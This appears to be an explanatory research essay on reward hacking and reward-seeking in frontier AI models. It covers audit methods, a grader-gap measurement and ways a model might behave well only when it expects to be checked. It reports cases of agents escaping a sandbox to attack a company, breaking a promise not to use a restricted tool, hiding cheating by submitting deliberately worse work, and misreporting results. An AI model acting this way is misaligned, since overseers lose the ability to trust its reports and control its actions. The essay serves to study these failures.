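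Earlier audits had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same kind of exercise, or in 3.4% of successful attempts. Part of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly the auditors looked. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR first inspected runs of OpenAI's o3 with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three families of tasks where it had found cheating, and found many more cases because many attempts to cheat had failed. Inspecting only high-scoring runs misses these failed attempts, which are evidence of what a model tries to do.

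Even a reliably measured low rate of cheating may not hold under other conditions. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A test of 25 scenarios, each repeated a few times, could easily miss behaviour that appears only when many agents work together for a long time.

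### Why the rate might have fallen

Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic may have removed exploits from its training tasks, as Thaman did when hardening a benchmark, so that cheating never earned reward. It may instead have left some exploits in place but caught or penalised their use often enough that honest work earned more reward. Or the model may have learned what graders check, and may still cheat where a check seems unlikely.

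Cheating could also have stopped earning more reward than honest work without any change in the graders, because a more capable model earns more reward by working honestly. The improvement would then depend on how hard the tasks are, and cheating could return when developers give the same model problems it can't solve.

For an August 2026 study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on many of its real training environments that were open to exploits. The model learned to cheat, and this habit developed into more serious misbehaviour outside training. Anthropic thinks this is a plausible picture of what its normal training might produce without the "significant effort" it puts into preventing and detecting cheating.

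Preventing exploits removes them, though, while detecting some of them only makes them harder to use. Comparing a run that had both remedies with a run that had neither cannot show which remedy was responsible for the difference. The study also acknowledges that the industry has no general solution.

### Models that track what the grader rewards

A model that has learned to pass graders' checks may have learned only habits, such as not editing test files, without representing a grader at all. A more worrying possibility is *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward.

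Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit rather than to gain reward, and a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that aims to do the task properly whenever the grader is right.

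Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related risks. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written like news articles or textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain feature of computer code and a developer that preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The team then compared the code that the two copies wrote:

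$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

Here *f* is the feature, such as a compact way of building a list, and each rate is how often a copy uses it. If the documents only made the feature more familiar, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay near zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The team put these claims in training documents because a capable model might treat the same claims in a prompt as unreliable or as a test.

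The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, its tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little. So the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

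In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
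|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke its promise about as often without any of the documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. This suggests that it had already been acting on something like that belief.

The measurement gave sensible results on models with known habits. Højmark and colleagues found an average gap of 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post by the same team, reports that the gap changed far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had taken up cheating less thoroughly in similar training.

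In tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, two versions of o3 explicitly mentioned what a grader would want in 30% to 32% of their recorded reasoning, and acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. One was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But the written reasoning often does not match the final action, so the gap is the better measure. It also measures something slightly different, namely how far the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, whether or not it reasons about them in words.

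OpenAI never released these versions of o3 to the public. The results show that capability training can increase reward-seeking, but they don't show how much reward-seeking remains in the models Gray Swan tested.

The evidence on newer models is less direct and comes from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. The companion post cites two of Anthropic's. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

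The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, gives a broader measure. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

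From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, cheating on Gray Swan's test fell by 10 points, while test-awareness in Anthropic's audits rose by 4 points. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different scenarios. But such a small rise in awareness is unlikely to explain the whole drop in cheating, unless Opus 5.5 also behaves differently from Opus 5 when it recognizes a test.

### How deterrence could return

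Unlike gradient descent, a policy that reasons about its grader can weigh risks, as a burglar does. It can also abandon a cheat halfway or choose honest work instead, which are two of the conditions that make it possible to deter human attackers.

The earlier threshold for a penalty of *c* applies to such a model too, except that its belief about the chance of detection, *q*, takes the place of the raters' actual rejection rate. Cheating looks worthwhile only when

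$$q < \frac{1-h}{1+c}$$

With *h* at 0.2 and *c* at 1, the model would cheat whenever it estimated the chance of detection at below 40%. The payoffs need not be real, because a deployed model usually receives no reward but may still act on its prediction of what a grader would reward.

Whether the model cheats depends on how likely it thinks detection is on the task in front of it. Suppose half its tasks look like tests, where it expects detection 90% of the time, and half look like private work, where it expects detection 5% of the time. If it couldn't tell the two apart, it would expect the average, 47.5%, and stay honest on both. Because it can, it stays honest on the tests and cheats on the private work, so anyone who measured its cheating with tests would find almost none.

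Ordinary training can produce the same split without any reasoning, because a policy can learn to use an exploit only on the kinds of task where graders accept it. A model that reasons can also apply its expectations to situations that training never covered, and change its behavior as soon as it learns something new about the checks.

A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that this may already be happening. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice describes a task designed to offer a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

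peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered one environment. The added line may also have worked in a more innocent way, by making it clear that someone cared how the agent behaved. On a broader set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss, because the model misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark that peralice had not designed as a trap.

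Stated penalties have had mixed effects. Kouremetis added an instruction to solve each exercise legitimately, then a stricter version that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across the 22 models, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the prompts increased cheating in four. The models that kept cheating switched from searching the web to probing the test's own systems. They seem to have replaced one exploit with another without any further training.

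Rejection deterred agents less in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of about 20,000 agents. The agents could see their teammates' submissions, and Vaid changed only the label on a cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, and most copied one labeled as rejected, but when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. These agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so even a rejected example left them more likely to cheat than no example. Seeing a failed cheat lowers an agent's estimate of its chances, but it also shows the agent how to cheat.

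The risk of detection can also lead a model to hide its cheating better instead of stopping. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Better checks by human raters therefore deter a reasoning policy only from the mistakes it expects them to notice. Once reviewers test the cinema program with longer queues, the old shortcut becomes unattractive. But if the policy can work out that they seldom test the queues on which another program fails, that program becomes its best option when it can't solve the problem.

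Developers could respond by making checks unpredictable, so that the model has to expect one on any piece of work. With *h* at 0.2, random audits of 5% of the work would deter cheating if the model believed it would lose more than 15 points for a detected cheat. The audits would have to be able to detect the cheat, and the model would have to believe they were happening. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* instead proposes making safe behaviour more attractive by giving a model the reward it wants unless developers notice it acting dangerously. This incentive still depends on what developers notice.

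### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A low cheating rate fits all three explanations, but they lead to different expectations about other observations.

| Observation | If exploits earned nothing in training | If exploits earned less than honest work | If the model learned what graders check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit of training answers | Graders approved almost no exploits | Graders approved some, but less often than honest attempts | Graders kept approving the kinds they miss |
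| Much harder tasks | Known exploits stay rare | Cheating rises | Cheating rises where checks look weak |
| The model believes that nobody will check | Little change | Little change | Cheating rises |

Auditing training answers would give the most direct evidence, and only developers can do it. The audit has to be independent of the graders, because a log of their verdicts doesn't record the exploits they missed. Developers could publish how often each kind of exploit appeared during training, how often graders approved it, and how often honest attempts at the same tasks succeeded.

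Outsiders can test this by varying task difficulty. If cheating fell only because models now solve most test problems, it should rise on problems they rarely solve. Thaman saw such a rise in 13 earlier models, and repeating the test on the newest models would show whether it persists.

Testing models on new exploits would provide another check. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts whose use software can reliably detect in realistic programming tasks, to test whether a warning about some kinds of cheating also prevents kinds it doesn't mention. The same tasks could test whether training has taught a model to do tasks as intended. Such a model should leave an unfamiliar exploit alone, while a model whose developers had closed exploits one at a time might still use it.

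To test what a model does when it expects no check, researchers have to convince it that its work won't be checked. Telling it in the prompt that nobody is watching could make it more suspicious. Højmark and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using invented documents. A developer could use the same method on a finished model, after safety training, with documents about which kinds of work are checked. If the model behaved the same regardless of what was in the documents, the expectation of being checked would be a poor explanation for its low cheating rate.

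This test might not stay reliable. In an online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the test works partly because nobody yet uses it to set rewards in training. If developers rewarded models for a small grader gap, training would favour any model with a small gap, including a model that had learned to distrust the documents.
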